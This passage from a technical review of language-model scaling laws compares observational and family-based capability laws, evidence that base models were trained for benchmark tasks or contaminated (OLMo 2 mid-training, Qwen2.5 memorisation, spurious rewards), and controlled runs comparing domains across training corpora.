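The result, C̄, is the model's Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs. For GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, where the solved examples in the prompt include reasoning steps, the published line is P = 2.04 log10 C̄ − 5.53, with C̄ in units of 1e21 FLOPs. The paper also gives P as a weighted sum of seven benchmark scores, excluding GSM8K. For Llama 2 7B, that sum is about −1.64, so log10 C̄ = (−1.64 + 5.53) / 2.04 = 1.91. This is about 8.0e22 FLOPs, close to the real 8.4e22.

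The table applies the same formula to four models, using the benchmark scores that Ruan and colleagues published. The predicted score is the one that corresponds to P.

| Model | P | Predicted GSM8K score | Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs | Actual FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −1.64 | 16% | 8.0e22 | 8.4e22 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.42 | 60% | 8.2e23 | 8.4e23 |
| BLOOM 176B | −2.32 | 9% | 3.7e22 | 3.9e23 |
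| Phi-2 | 0.81 | 69% | 1.3e24 | 2.3e22 |

The predicted scores of all four models lie on one smooth rising curve when the models are ordered by equivalent compute. No such curve could pass through the scores if the models were ordered by actual compute, because Phi-2 would come first and BLOOM third. BLOOM, a very large multilingual model from 2022, performs like a Llama 2 model with a tenth of its compute. Phi-2 has only 2.7 billion parameters but performs like a Llama 2 model with more than 50 times its compute. Microsoft trained the Phi models largely on synthetic text, and the figure for Phi-2 leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

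The published formulas also give a slope and a threshold for each task on this common axis. BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. Self-consistency means sampling several chains of thought and combining their answers.

| Task | Slope per tenfold compute | Threshold in Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 4.2e22 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 1.0e23 |
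| Unscrambling words | 2.00 | 1.1e24 |
| Questions in Persian | 2.32 | 4.3e24 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 1.09 | 2.4e25 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 2.04 | 5.1e23 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought and self-consistency | 2.19 | 4.2e23 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | 1.26 | 7.3e24 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought | 1.62 | 1.3e24 |

The two thresholds for answer-only prompting are extrapolations, since the largest base model in the original data was trained with only 6.3e24 FLOPs. Even so, the prompting method changes the GSM8K threshold by a factor of nearly 50, which is more than the gap between the thresholds for subtraction and word unscrambling.

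### Predicting stronger models

Ruan and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4e22 FLOPs) and predicting the performance of the 30 stronger ones. They used only the 47 weaker models for all fitting, including the principal components.

The researchers began with four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, two in arithmetic and two in language. Too many of the weaker models had already mastered the arithmetic at the usual cutoff, so the researchers lowered the cutoff for those tasks to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the predictors. With dozens of models plotted, the sudden jumps became steep but smooth S-curves. The law often predicted where the rise would occur from models that scored only slightly above chance. Training compute predicted the stronger models' performance much less accurately,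 and parameter count was less accurate still. On one further task, transliterating words into phonetic symbols, the law predicted a rise but got its shape wrong. The researchers suspect that their benchmarks didn't cover the skill.

This is relevant to the dispute about emergence, but only for averages across many models. Equivalent compute already includes a model's measured abilities, so a smooth curve on that axis doesn't show that a developer who scales up one recipe will see smooth progress. When the researchers checked single families, they found that predicting from compute usually requires at least five models. For both Qwen1.5 and OPT, extrapolation worked well on one task and poorly on another.

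The second group of tests used AgentBench and AgentBoard, which score models on tasks that take many steps, such as operating software. These models had been through post-training, and several were proprietary, so no compute curve was possible. The researchers held back the top tenth of models on each benchmark and fitted the law to the rest. It accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard. When they held back the top fifth on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low. HumanEval had the largest weight in the formula for each benchmark.

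They also predicted how much chain of thought and self-consistency help on GSM8K. They call these post-training techniques, although both only change how people use a finished model. For chain of thought they put eight worked solutions in the prompt, and for self-consistency they sampled five solutions. The published formulas imply these scores:

| Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs | Answer only | Chain of thought | With self-consistency |
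|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4e22 | 6% | 17% | 18% |
| 8.4e23 | 17% | 61% | 66% |

At the lower level, chain of thought helps about as much as using ten times the compute. At the higher level, a model that gives only answers would need roughly 70 times the compute to match it. Self-consistency adds little in either row. A domain's slope can thus depend on a technique unrelated to how the model was trained. Compute again predicted performance less reliably than the capabilities did. It came closest to matching them on BIG-Bench Hard, probably because averaging over many tasks removes noise, and it clearly failed there only for Phi.

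In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas so that they could test them on models that did not exist yet. By September, they had 20 new base models to test, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well. Those for GSM8K were reasonable, though somewhat off for answer-only prompting, and they still beat forecasts based on compute. This is stronger evidence than the first holdout test, because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit the new models.

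Forecasting how well Llama 3.1 405B will unscramble words requires its scores on the eight standard benchmarks. The 8.4e22 FLOP cutoff applies only to the models used for fitting. In July 2024, the researchers revised the paper to emphasise that the predictions come from benchmark scores, not training compute.

The formulas may forecast well without their weights revealing what a task requires. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight belongs to XWinograd, which tests understanding of pronouns in several languages, and is well above HumanEval's. In the formula for GSM8K with chain of thought, XWinograd's weight is negative. Skill with pronouns probably doesn't matter this much for subtraction or hurt performance on word problems. Benchmark scores rise and fall together, so a regression can shift weight among them with little effect on its predictions.

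*What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) applies the idea to a scaling law for models that handle both text and images. Replacing parameter count with a capability score reduced the average error from 0.038 to 0.009 across two families of language models. The approach needs nearly complete data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) applies it to a table of public scores with 77 percent of the entries missing, where some benchmarks had results for only two models. A method that used whatever scores were available for each model gave better predictions.

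### Separating the recipe from the resources

The original method can't forecast a model before someone has trained it. In principle the second equation could do this, but it gives every family its own slopes and starting levels, and most families have too few models to estimate both. *Sloth* addresses the problem by letting families differ only in their starting levels. For each skill k,

skill_k = α_fk + β_k1 log N + β_k2 log D + β_k3 log N log D

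where N and D are again parameters and training tokens. The first term belongs to the family, and the other three are the same for all families. One small model is then enough to estimate a new family's starting level, and the shared terms predict its larger models. Keeping N and D apart also allows for skills that benefit more from a bigger model than from more text.

This approach needs fewer free parameters than fitting a separate compute curve for each benchmark with family-specific starting levels. With 12 benchmarks, 3 skills and 30 families, its simplest version has 159 parameters, while the separate curves have 396. The researchers tested the approach by using data from only the smallest model in a family to predict the scores of the family's other models. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives, which included a version of Ruan and colleagues' method adapted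 to predict from compute.

The three skills are reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, which the researchers named based on the benchmarks that depended on each. Knowledge, which covers HellaSwag, ARC and Winogrande, responded most to resources and seemed to depend less on the model family. On some benchmarks, a version of the scaling law with one starting level for all families predicted about as well as the full version. That simpler version is close to a compute-only baseline, and where it works, a developer's recipe matters little once model size and training tokens are known.

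Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), whose group overlaps with the one behind Sloth, give the same structure a more rigorous statistical basis in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They treat each family's starting levels as random draws from a common distribution, prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, and calculate a margin of error for each estimate. They also define each skill in advance by tying it to one benchmark: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense and BIG-Bench Hard for logic and language.

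The data cover 285 models in 170 families, counting each post-trained version as a separate family. The table shows how strongly each skill responds to model size and training tokens, in units of the typical spread between families, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Mathematics | Instructions | Common sense | Logic and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log N | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.66 (0.11) |
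| log D | 0.77 (0.09) | 0.32 (0.09) | 0.38 (0.08) | 0.45 (0.15) |

If a developer increases size and tokens by the same factor, their effects sum to 1.2 for mathematics and common sense, 1.1 for logic and 0.5 for instructions. So relative to the differences between families, instruction following improves less than half as fast with resources as the other skills. These sums leave out the interaction of size and tokens, which is near zero for the other three skills but makes instruction following improve faster in larger models. Cai and colleagues find the slow improvement unsurprising, since models often learn to follow instructions in post-training.

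The framework also gives a 95 percent interval for each forecast, and nearly all the intervals for held-out models contained the actual score. The intervals were wide for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, because scores on these benchmarks don't follow model size closely.

How to divide compute between model size and training tokens is much less certain. Both papers calculate the split that maximises one skill on a fixed compute budget, and their answers are nearly opposite.

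| Skill | Source | Budget in FLOPs | Best size | Best number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, including mathematics | *Sloth* | 3.3e22 | 31 billion | 0.18 trillion |
| Knowledge, including HellaSwag | *Sloth* | 3.3e22 | 0.37 billion | 15 trillion |
| Mathematics | Cai and colleagues | 1.6e22 | 0.18 billion | 15 trillion |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | Cai and colleagues | 1.6e22 | 18 billion | 0.15 trillion |

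In the Sloth results, mathematics calls for a large model trained on little text, and common sense calls for a tiny model trained on a lot of text. Cai and colleagues found the reverse. The skills don't match exactly, because Sloth's reasoning skill combines mathematics with logic puzzles and exam questions. But every row also hits a limit the researchers set on the number of tokens, which suggests that the data barely constrain the balance between model size and amount of text.

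A likely reason is that many developers train every size in a family on the same number of tokens, as Meta did with Llama 2. The effect of tokens then has to be estimated largely by comparing families. Families trained on more tokens also tend to be newer, and their developers may have included more mathematics in the training data. Better-chosen data could therefore explain part of the strong effect of tokens on mathematics in Cai and colleagues' table.

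### What happens to targeted training

An observational scaling law removes part of the scatter around a pooled compute curve. This helps a forecaster, who treats the scatter as error, but it also discards what someone would measure to learn what developers targeted.

If a developer adds mathematics and code to a model's pretraining text, the model's scores on GSM8K and HumanEval rise, and so do its principal capabilities. The law then predicts a higher score on other mathematical tests, probably correctly. But the model has only moved further right along the curve, so anyone who looks for targeted work above the curve will miss it.

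Phi-2 shows how large the effect can be. At its training compute of 2.3e22 FLOPs, the Llama 2 line for GSM8K with chain of thought predicts a score of 6 percent, while the law predicts 69 percent from Phi-2's benchmark scores. The 63-point difference comes from everything that distinguishes Phi's recipe from Llama 2's, and the law includes all of it in its measure of capability. This is also why the principal capabilities could explain Phi's performance on BIG-Bench Hard when compute could not.

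CodeLlama 7B is a cleaner case because Meta made it by training Llama 2 7B further, mainly on code. The extra training raised its compute by about a quarter. Its HumanEval score rose from 12.8 to 33.5 percent, while its MMLU score fell from 43.8 to 31.1 percent. In the formula for BIG-Bench Hard with chain of thought, which gives HumanEval a large weight, its Llama-2-equivalent compute rises from 7.5e22 to 1.6e23 FLOPs. In the formula for GSM8K, it falls from 8.0e22 to 5.1e22 FLOPs. The equivalent compute therefore depends on the task, and a large value may come from training data aimed at a neighbouring domain.

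A model can still lie above an observational curve if its training raised one score without raising related ones. Leaked test questions could do this, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for leaks. A gap above the observational curve is therefore a sign of narrow preparation for one test, unlike a gap above a compute-only curve, which includes the effect of all the work that went into the domain.

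Sloth and the framework from Cai and colleagues give each model family its own starting level. This is closer to what a baseline needs, because it separates the training recipe from the resources used. But a starting level combines the effect of targeted data with everything else that makes a family efficient, such as cleaner text or a better architecture. It is also relative to other families, so it can't show effort common to all developers.

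Comparing domains within one model helps with the first of these problems. General efficiency should raise a model's equivalent compute by a similar factor in every domain, whereas targeted training should raise it mainly in the targeted domain. The next table shows each model's equivalent compute divided by its actual compute, based on scores published by Ruan and colleagues. Equivalent compute comes from a line through the log-odds of Llama 2 7B and 70B on each benchmark, after correcting HellaSwag for guessing.

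| Model | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Phi-2 | 2.1 | 220 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.015 | 54 |

BLOOM is at most a fifth as compute-efficient as Llama 2 in both domains, which looks like general inefficiency. Phi-2 is about twice as efficient as Llama 2 at common sense about everyday scenes and about 220 times as efficient at programming, so most of its advantage is specific to code. DeepSeek-Coder gained in programming and lost heavily in common sense. These factors are rough because each line is based on only two models, and the programming figures for Phi-2 and DeepSeek-Coder are extrapolated beyond the larger one. Still, errors in the lines are unlikely to explain contrasts this large.

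All these factors are relative to Llama 2, so if Meta put extra code into Llama 2's pretraining data, the programming factors for Phi-2 and DeepSeek-Coder understate how much targeted data contributed.

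## 2024 to 2025: Evidence that base models had already been trained for the tests

Few developers publish their pretraining text, so outsiders usually can't check it for data aimed at a particular domain. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) looked for signs of such data in benchmark scores instead. They compared newer and older base models at equal compute, then fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data and compared them again.

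Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. For example, a developer might add instruction data to the pretraining text, or choose the mix of web pages and code that gives the best benchmark scores. Neither requires the test questions themselves. Having those in the training text is contamination, which researchers agree should not happen. They consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it is a problem for a compute-only baseline, as is contamination.

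### The lead of newer models

The study covers 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, whose developers stated the number of training tokens and mentioned no fine-tuning. The researchers divided the models at November 2023 because technical reports began to describe training on the test task around then. Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo had instruction data in their pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to resemble question answering, and Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by testing candidates on benchmarks.

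The researchers fitted this regression to the scores on each benchmark:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. Scores stay flat until log C reaches c, then rise linearly with slope α. The coefficient θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. It remained with a dividing date of September 2023 (7.4 and 15.8 points) or January 2024 (5.6 and 14.6 points).

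They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For multiple choice, they used about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from benchmarks other than MMLU. For mathematics, they used about 600,000 problems with solutions (200 million tokens). Each model went through the data three times. For Llama 2 7B, the mathematics data added only 0.03 percent to the compute used in pretraining. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on both benchmarks and not statistically significant. The newer models had improved little and the older ones far more, with double-digit gains for some that had previously been guessing.

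Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They fine-tuned older models for a single pass and compared them with the same models before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups again removed the difference. They also tested a classifier given only a model's compute and GSM8K score, which could tell older from newer models 74 percent of the time. After the older models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, the classifier did little better than chance.

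These experiments show that practice on the task is enough to produce the lead, but they are weaker evidence that nothing else contributed. In the researchers' causal analysis, the part of the GSM8K lead that practice doesn't explain is estimated at zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The analysis could therefore have missed a real improvement of up to about 6 points, but not one of 19 points.

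Release date is also an imperfect sign that a model was trained on the test task. Models trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and giving all the models the same fine-tuning removed this lead too. Several of the bilingual models, including the Baichuan and InternLM families, were released before November 2023. Some of the older models were probably trained on the test task as well, so the comparison by date probably understates the effect.

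### Practice without the questions

Memorised test questions could also have given newer models an advantage, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of two other tests. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the text of each answer. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the lead.

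Switching MMLU from lettered multiple choice to cloze scoring cut the newer models' lead to less than a point. They had become better at choosing a letter, but there was little sign that they knew more about the test's 57 subjects.

The table shows how many points newer models lead by at equal compute. The third column gives only the size of the remaining gap, because the gap can favour either group.

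| Benchmark | Lead before fine-tuning | Gap after | Significant after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| ARC, with lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 | No |
| HellaSwag, with lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 | No |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MATH, hardest problems | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |

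Access to GPQA's questions is restricted, and MuSR was still new when the researchers used it, so questions from either test are unlikely to have leaked into training data. Newer models still led on both, but giving older and newer models the same fine-tuning removed the lead. Using a secret or recent test therefore doesn't prevent developers from training models on the kind of task it contains.

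After fine-tuning, a significant lead remained on MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers reduced MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap was 1.6 points and no longer significant. For MATH, they suspect their fine-tuning data contained too little equation formatting. They didn't test this, and real progress in difficult mathematics could also explain the remaining lead.

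### Emergence at a smaller scale

The same fine-tuning also made sudden jumps in ability appear at lower compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning and estimated the compute at which scores began to rise above guessing.

| Examples practised | MMLU starts to rise at | GSM8K starts to rise at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3e22 FLOPs | 2.2e22 FLOPs |
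| 16,000 | 1.1e21 | 9.1e21 |
| 64,000 | 5.6e20 | 4.2e21 |
| 320,000 | not reported | 1.3e21 |

After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the starting point for MMLU fell 23-fold. A straight line against log compute then explained 95 percent of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 63 percent before. Changing the metric did not have this effect, since MMLU results still rose sharply under the continuous Brier score, as Du and colleagues had also found.

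The flat part of the MMLU curve therefore seems to come largely from models' unfamiliarity with lettered options. This fits the later experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which copies of a small model scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required form. The shift on GSM8K is harder to interpret, because worked solutions can teach a model mathematics as well as how to format an answer.

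Fine-tuning also shrank the differences between model families. Before it, Qwen1.5 beat Llama 2 at equal compute, and every Pythia model scored no better than chance on either benchmark. Afterwards, all three followed similar curves. This suggests that the family-specific starting levels in observational scaling laws partly reflect training on the test task.

### Mid-training

Most of this evidence is indirect, but the Allen Institute for AI has published the data and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo 2 models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how mid-training changed the models. The developers first trained the 7B model on 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95 percent of them from the web. They then trained three copies on 50 billion more tokens each, in different random orders, while lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters)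 to zero. The released base model is the average of the three copies.

About half of the new mixture was web text. The developers selected it with filters, one of which was trained to recognise explanatory Reddit posts and instructions paired with answers. Another 17 percent was instruction data and 21 percent was mathematics, most of it synthetic. The developers emphasised mathematics because the model had done poorly at it after pretraining. The mathematics data included arithmetic drills, GSM8K's training problems, copies of those problems with different numbers, and billions of tokens of new problems in the same style. The developers used 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions to choose among data sources and kept the other 1,119 for the final score.

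The next table shows scores before and after mid-training, in percent. The last column converts the 7B model's gain into an equivalent increase in compute. The conversion uses a line through the log-odds of the 7B and 32B models' scores before mid-training, with MMLU corrected for guessing.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 32B | Equivalent compute for 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 24.1 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 56.2 → 78.8 | 14× |
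| Reading with calculation (DROP) | 40.7 → 60.8 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 57.2 → 74.3 | 11× |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 29.0 → 36.9 | 34.6 → 46.7 | 40.6 → 50.2 | 4× |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 59.8 → 63.7 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 72.9 → 74.9 | 1.8× |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 74.6 → 78.0 | 80.3 → 81.9 | 85.4 → 88.0 | 1.7× |

For the 7B model, all three mid-training runs together used less than 4 percent of the training tokens. On GSM8K, they had about the same effect as 14 times the compute. The 1B model's GSM8K score rose from 3.3 to 43.8 percent after mid-training. Plotting only the released base models would put the GSM8K threshold at about 5e22 FLOPs, while plotting the checkpoints from before mid-training would put it at about 8e23. The choice of checkpoints would matter much less for trivia.

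Lowering the learning rate would have brought some improvement whatever the training data. To measure this, Walsh and colleagues continued training the 7B model for 50 billion tokens on its original mixture. MMLU rose by 2.0 points, about half of the full gain from mid-training. The score on the 200 GSM8K development questions fell from 28.5 to 27.0 percent, so the large gain in mathematics came from the new data.

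Very little of that data was necessary. In a smaller experiment, 576 million tokens, about 200 million of them mathematics, raised the score on the development questions from 28.5 to 63.5 percent but raised MMLU by only 0.3 points. A set of synthetic problems with solutions written as code lowered the score to 25.0 percent, but rewriting the solutions in ordinary language raised it to 65.5. The pretrained model probably already had much of the necessary arithmetic ability but lacked practice in writing out this kind of solution.

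The developers went further with the next generation of models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), by adding synthetic reasoning examples to a mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens. They judged candidate mixtures partly by how the resulting models performed after fine-tuning, so they were choosing base-model data partly for its effect after post-training.

### Memorised problems in Qwen2.5

There is also evidence of contamination in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each mathematics problem and let them continue. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the models reproduced the rest word for word.

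| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6 percent of these problems in shortened form, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2.0 percent. These results are strong evidence that the MATH-500 problems, and probably solutions to them, were in Qwen's training text. Minerva Math dates from 2022, but the models could reproduce almost none of it, so age alone doesn't explain which tests leaked.

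Reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards gave another reason for suspicion. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), as summarised in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

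Random rewards can have an effect because of clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. When rewards carry no information, the rule on average lowers probabilities that have risen past the upper limit and raises those that have fallen below the lower one. With a limit of 20 percent, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and can reach either. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the rule can only raise its probability. Random rewards therefore strengthen outputs that the model was already likely to produce, including any answers it has memorised.

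Wu and colleagues reproduced the gains on MATH-500, then repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement. With correct rewards, Qwen also surpassed the best of 16 answers it gave before this training, which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never did. Qwen therefore seems to be both contaminated and better at arithmetic than Llama, and its MATH-500 score doesn't separate the two effects.

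Part of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500 also came from the prompt format. The base model did much worse when the researchers put each problem into the official chat format. Reinforcement learning mostly restored the score it could already reach without that format. Testing a base model in the wrong format can therefore underestimate its ability and make later training look more effective than it was.

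Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to Qwen's habit of reasoning in code, which clipping strengthens. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorised answers as the explanation, as Wu and colleagues do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how concentrated a model's choices are. It argues that its training problems don't overlap with Qwen's, because none of the datasets appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. But Qwen's training data could still include copies of the problems from elsewhere on the web.

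*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) links the effect to mid-training. It compares OLMo 2 7B at the end of pretraining with the same model after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Both versions were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, but the outcomes differed, so mid-training must have changed how the model responds. Gains from random rewards are therefore uncertain evidence of contamination, and much less direct than the ability to complete half-finished problems.

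### Looking for an untargeted baseline

Older models are one possible baseline, and Pythia is probably the family in the sample of 56 that was least trained for the tests. Its training text, the Pile, probably contains little test-task data. But Pythia scores at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so we can conclude only that the thresholds for models not trained for the tests are above the 2e22 FLOPs used to train its largest version. The largest Llama 2 model used 8.4e23 FLOPs, but its web text may contain more test-task data, and comparing it with the largest current models still requires a long extrapolation.

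When a model's training data is published, researchers can choose a checkpoint from before the targeted stage. The best candidate in OLMo 2 is the control run that continued on the original mixture, because it benefited from a falling learning rate without the new mathematics data. Its pretraining text was still about 0.6 percent mathematical web pages and proofs and about 2 percent code, but researchers can measure these shares and vary them in controlled runs. The main limitation is scale, since the largest OLMo 2 model was trained with only 1.3e24 FLOPs.

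Newly written tests reduce the risk of memorised answers, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found no clear evidence that contamination had raised scores on AIME 2025. But the results on GPQA and MuSR show that a test can still favour models trained on its format, even if its questions weren't in their training data. Once published, questions can also enter later models' training data. Randomly generated problems avoid this, but arithmetic problems are easier to generate than history questions or realistic programming tasks.

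Equal fine-tuning corrects for differences in practice without requiring access to anyone's training data. But it does this by preparing every model heavily, so the resulting curve shows how well models perform a task after being taught it. The curve for models without such preparation remains unknown, and the 23-fold shift on MMLU suggests that the two can differ greatly.

With enough data, fine-tuning can supply most of the ability being tested. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, trained models on about 3.2 million mathematics questions with answers, starting from pretrained Qwen2.5 parameters or from random ones. The 1.5B model scored 90.1 percent on MATH-500 with pretraining and 74.4 percent without it. Correcting scores by fine-tuning on that much data would hide much of what pretraining contributed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used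 far less data, and their corrected scores still followed pretraining compute closely, with an R² of 0.99 on MMLU and 0.96 on GSM8K.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" defends equal fine-tuning as a fair way to compare models, rather than as a way to find the score a model would have had without training for the test. The researchers think nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. The researchers also note that people rarely use base models without adapting them first, so a score before adaptation may be a poor guide to how useful a model will be. In the 2010s, it was normal to fine-tune every model on a benchmark's training set before comparing them.

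This is a good argument for comparing models on one benchmark, but comparing domains also requires equal preparation in each domain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 200 million tokens for mathematics and 30 million for multiple choice, and there is no obvious way to decide which amounts are equivalent. How much each model improves after fine-tuning may be more useful for a baseline than its corrected score. A model that improves a lot has probably had little previous practice, so researchers could select such models and use their scores from before fine-tuning. A small improvement would not necessarily mean that a model had practiced, because the model could also be near the maximum score or too weak to learn the task.

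## 2025 to 2026: Controlled training runs that separate the domain from the data

Researchers who train their own models can change the corpus while holding compute fixed, which lets them test whether a scaling curve reflects the difficulty of the domain or the training data. If law is hard in itself, its curve should look much the same whatever corpus the models learned from. A curve that shifts with the corpus reflects the training data at least as much as the difficulty of law.

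### Ratios between domains

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models for such comparisons, 85 on each of three corpora. The Common Pile contains only public-domain and openly licensed text, including many academic and legal documents. DCLM-Baseline consists of filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC mixes web pages with synthetic rewrites.

All the models have the same architecture, and their training budgets range from 1e18 to 1e20 FLOPs. At each budget, the researchers trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that compute stayed the same, and estimated the best combination of size and tokens. Without this step, a domain could look hard only because the model size was badly chosen.

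Even the largest of these budgets is less than a hundredth of the compute at which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw MMLU scores begin to rise. Held and colleagues therefore measured loss on the test answers instead of accuracy, and compared domains in three steps:

1. Fit a power law to the loss E in each domain, E = α C^(−β), where C is compute and β is the rate of improvement.
2. Choose one domain as the baseline and divide the other domain's loss by the baseline's. The ratio is also a power law, G = γ C^Δ, where γ is the ratio of the two α values and Δ is the baseline's β minus the other domain's β.
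3. Check the sign of Δ. If it is negative, the other domain is catching up with the baseline. If it is positive, the gap is growing. The researchers interpret the sign only if it is statistically significant.

The ratio separates the starting gap, γ, from the difference in speed, Δ. A starting gap may mean only that one domain's text is more predictable. The difference in speed is closer to what a compute-only baseline is meant to measure.

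For example, in the Nemotron-CC models, the loss on MMLU's STEM subjects fell from 2.45 at 1e18 FLOPs to 1.56 at 1e20, so β is about 0.098. The loss on the humanities fell from 3.16 to 1.61 over the same range, so β is 0.146. Δ is therefore about −0.048, and the ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss shrinks from 1.29 to 1.03.

The next table shows the percentage by which each group of MMLU subjects lagged behind STEM at the smallest and largest budgets. The published gaps for Nemotron-CC differ slightly from the ratios above, perhaps because the researchers calculated them relative to the larger loss.

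| Training corpus | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29 → 5 or less | 16 → 5 or less | 19 → 5 or less |
| DCLM-Baseline | 21 → 12 | 8 → 2 | 4 → 0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 21 → 4 | 9 → 0 | 8 → 0 |

The humanities, which include law and philosophy here, start furthest behind on all three corpora, so some of the ranking stays the same when the data changes. But the slope of a domain's curve depends on the corpus, as does its starting level. On both web corpora the humanities start 21 percent behind STEM, yet the gap at 1e20 FLOPs is three times as large on DCLM-Baseline as on Nemotron-CC.

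Held and colleagues attribute these differences to coverage, since web pages contain little good legal and philosophical material. That fits the rapid catch-up on the Common Pile, but it doesn't explain why the humanities started furthest behind on that corpus, or why they caught up almost completely on Nemotron-CC, which also comes from the web.

Two power laws with different exponents cross instead of settling at the same level, although the researchers describe the groups as converging. If the Nemotron-CC lines continued, the humanities would overtake STEM at about 2e20 FLOPs and have a third less loss than STEM by 1e24, which is implausible. The formula leaves out the loss that no model can remove, so it is safest to treat the exponents as describing only the measured range.

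### English from different countries

Varieties of English make a cleaner test, because they share most of their grammar and vocabulary and should be about equally difficult. Held and colleagues measured loss on written texts from the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for each country, and used US English as the baseline.

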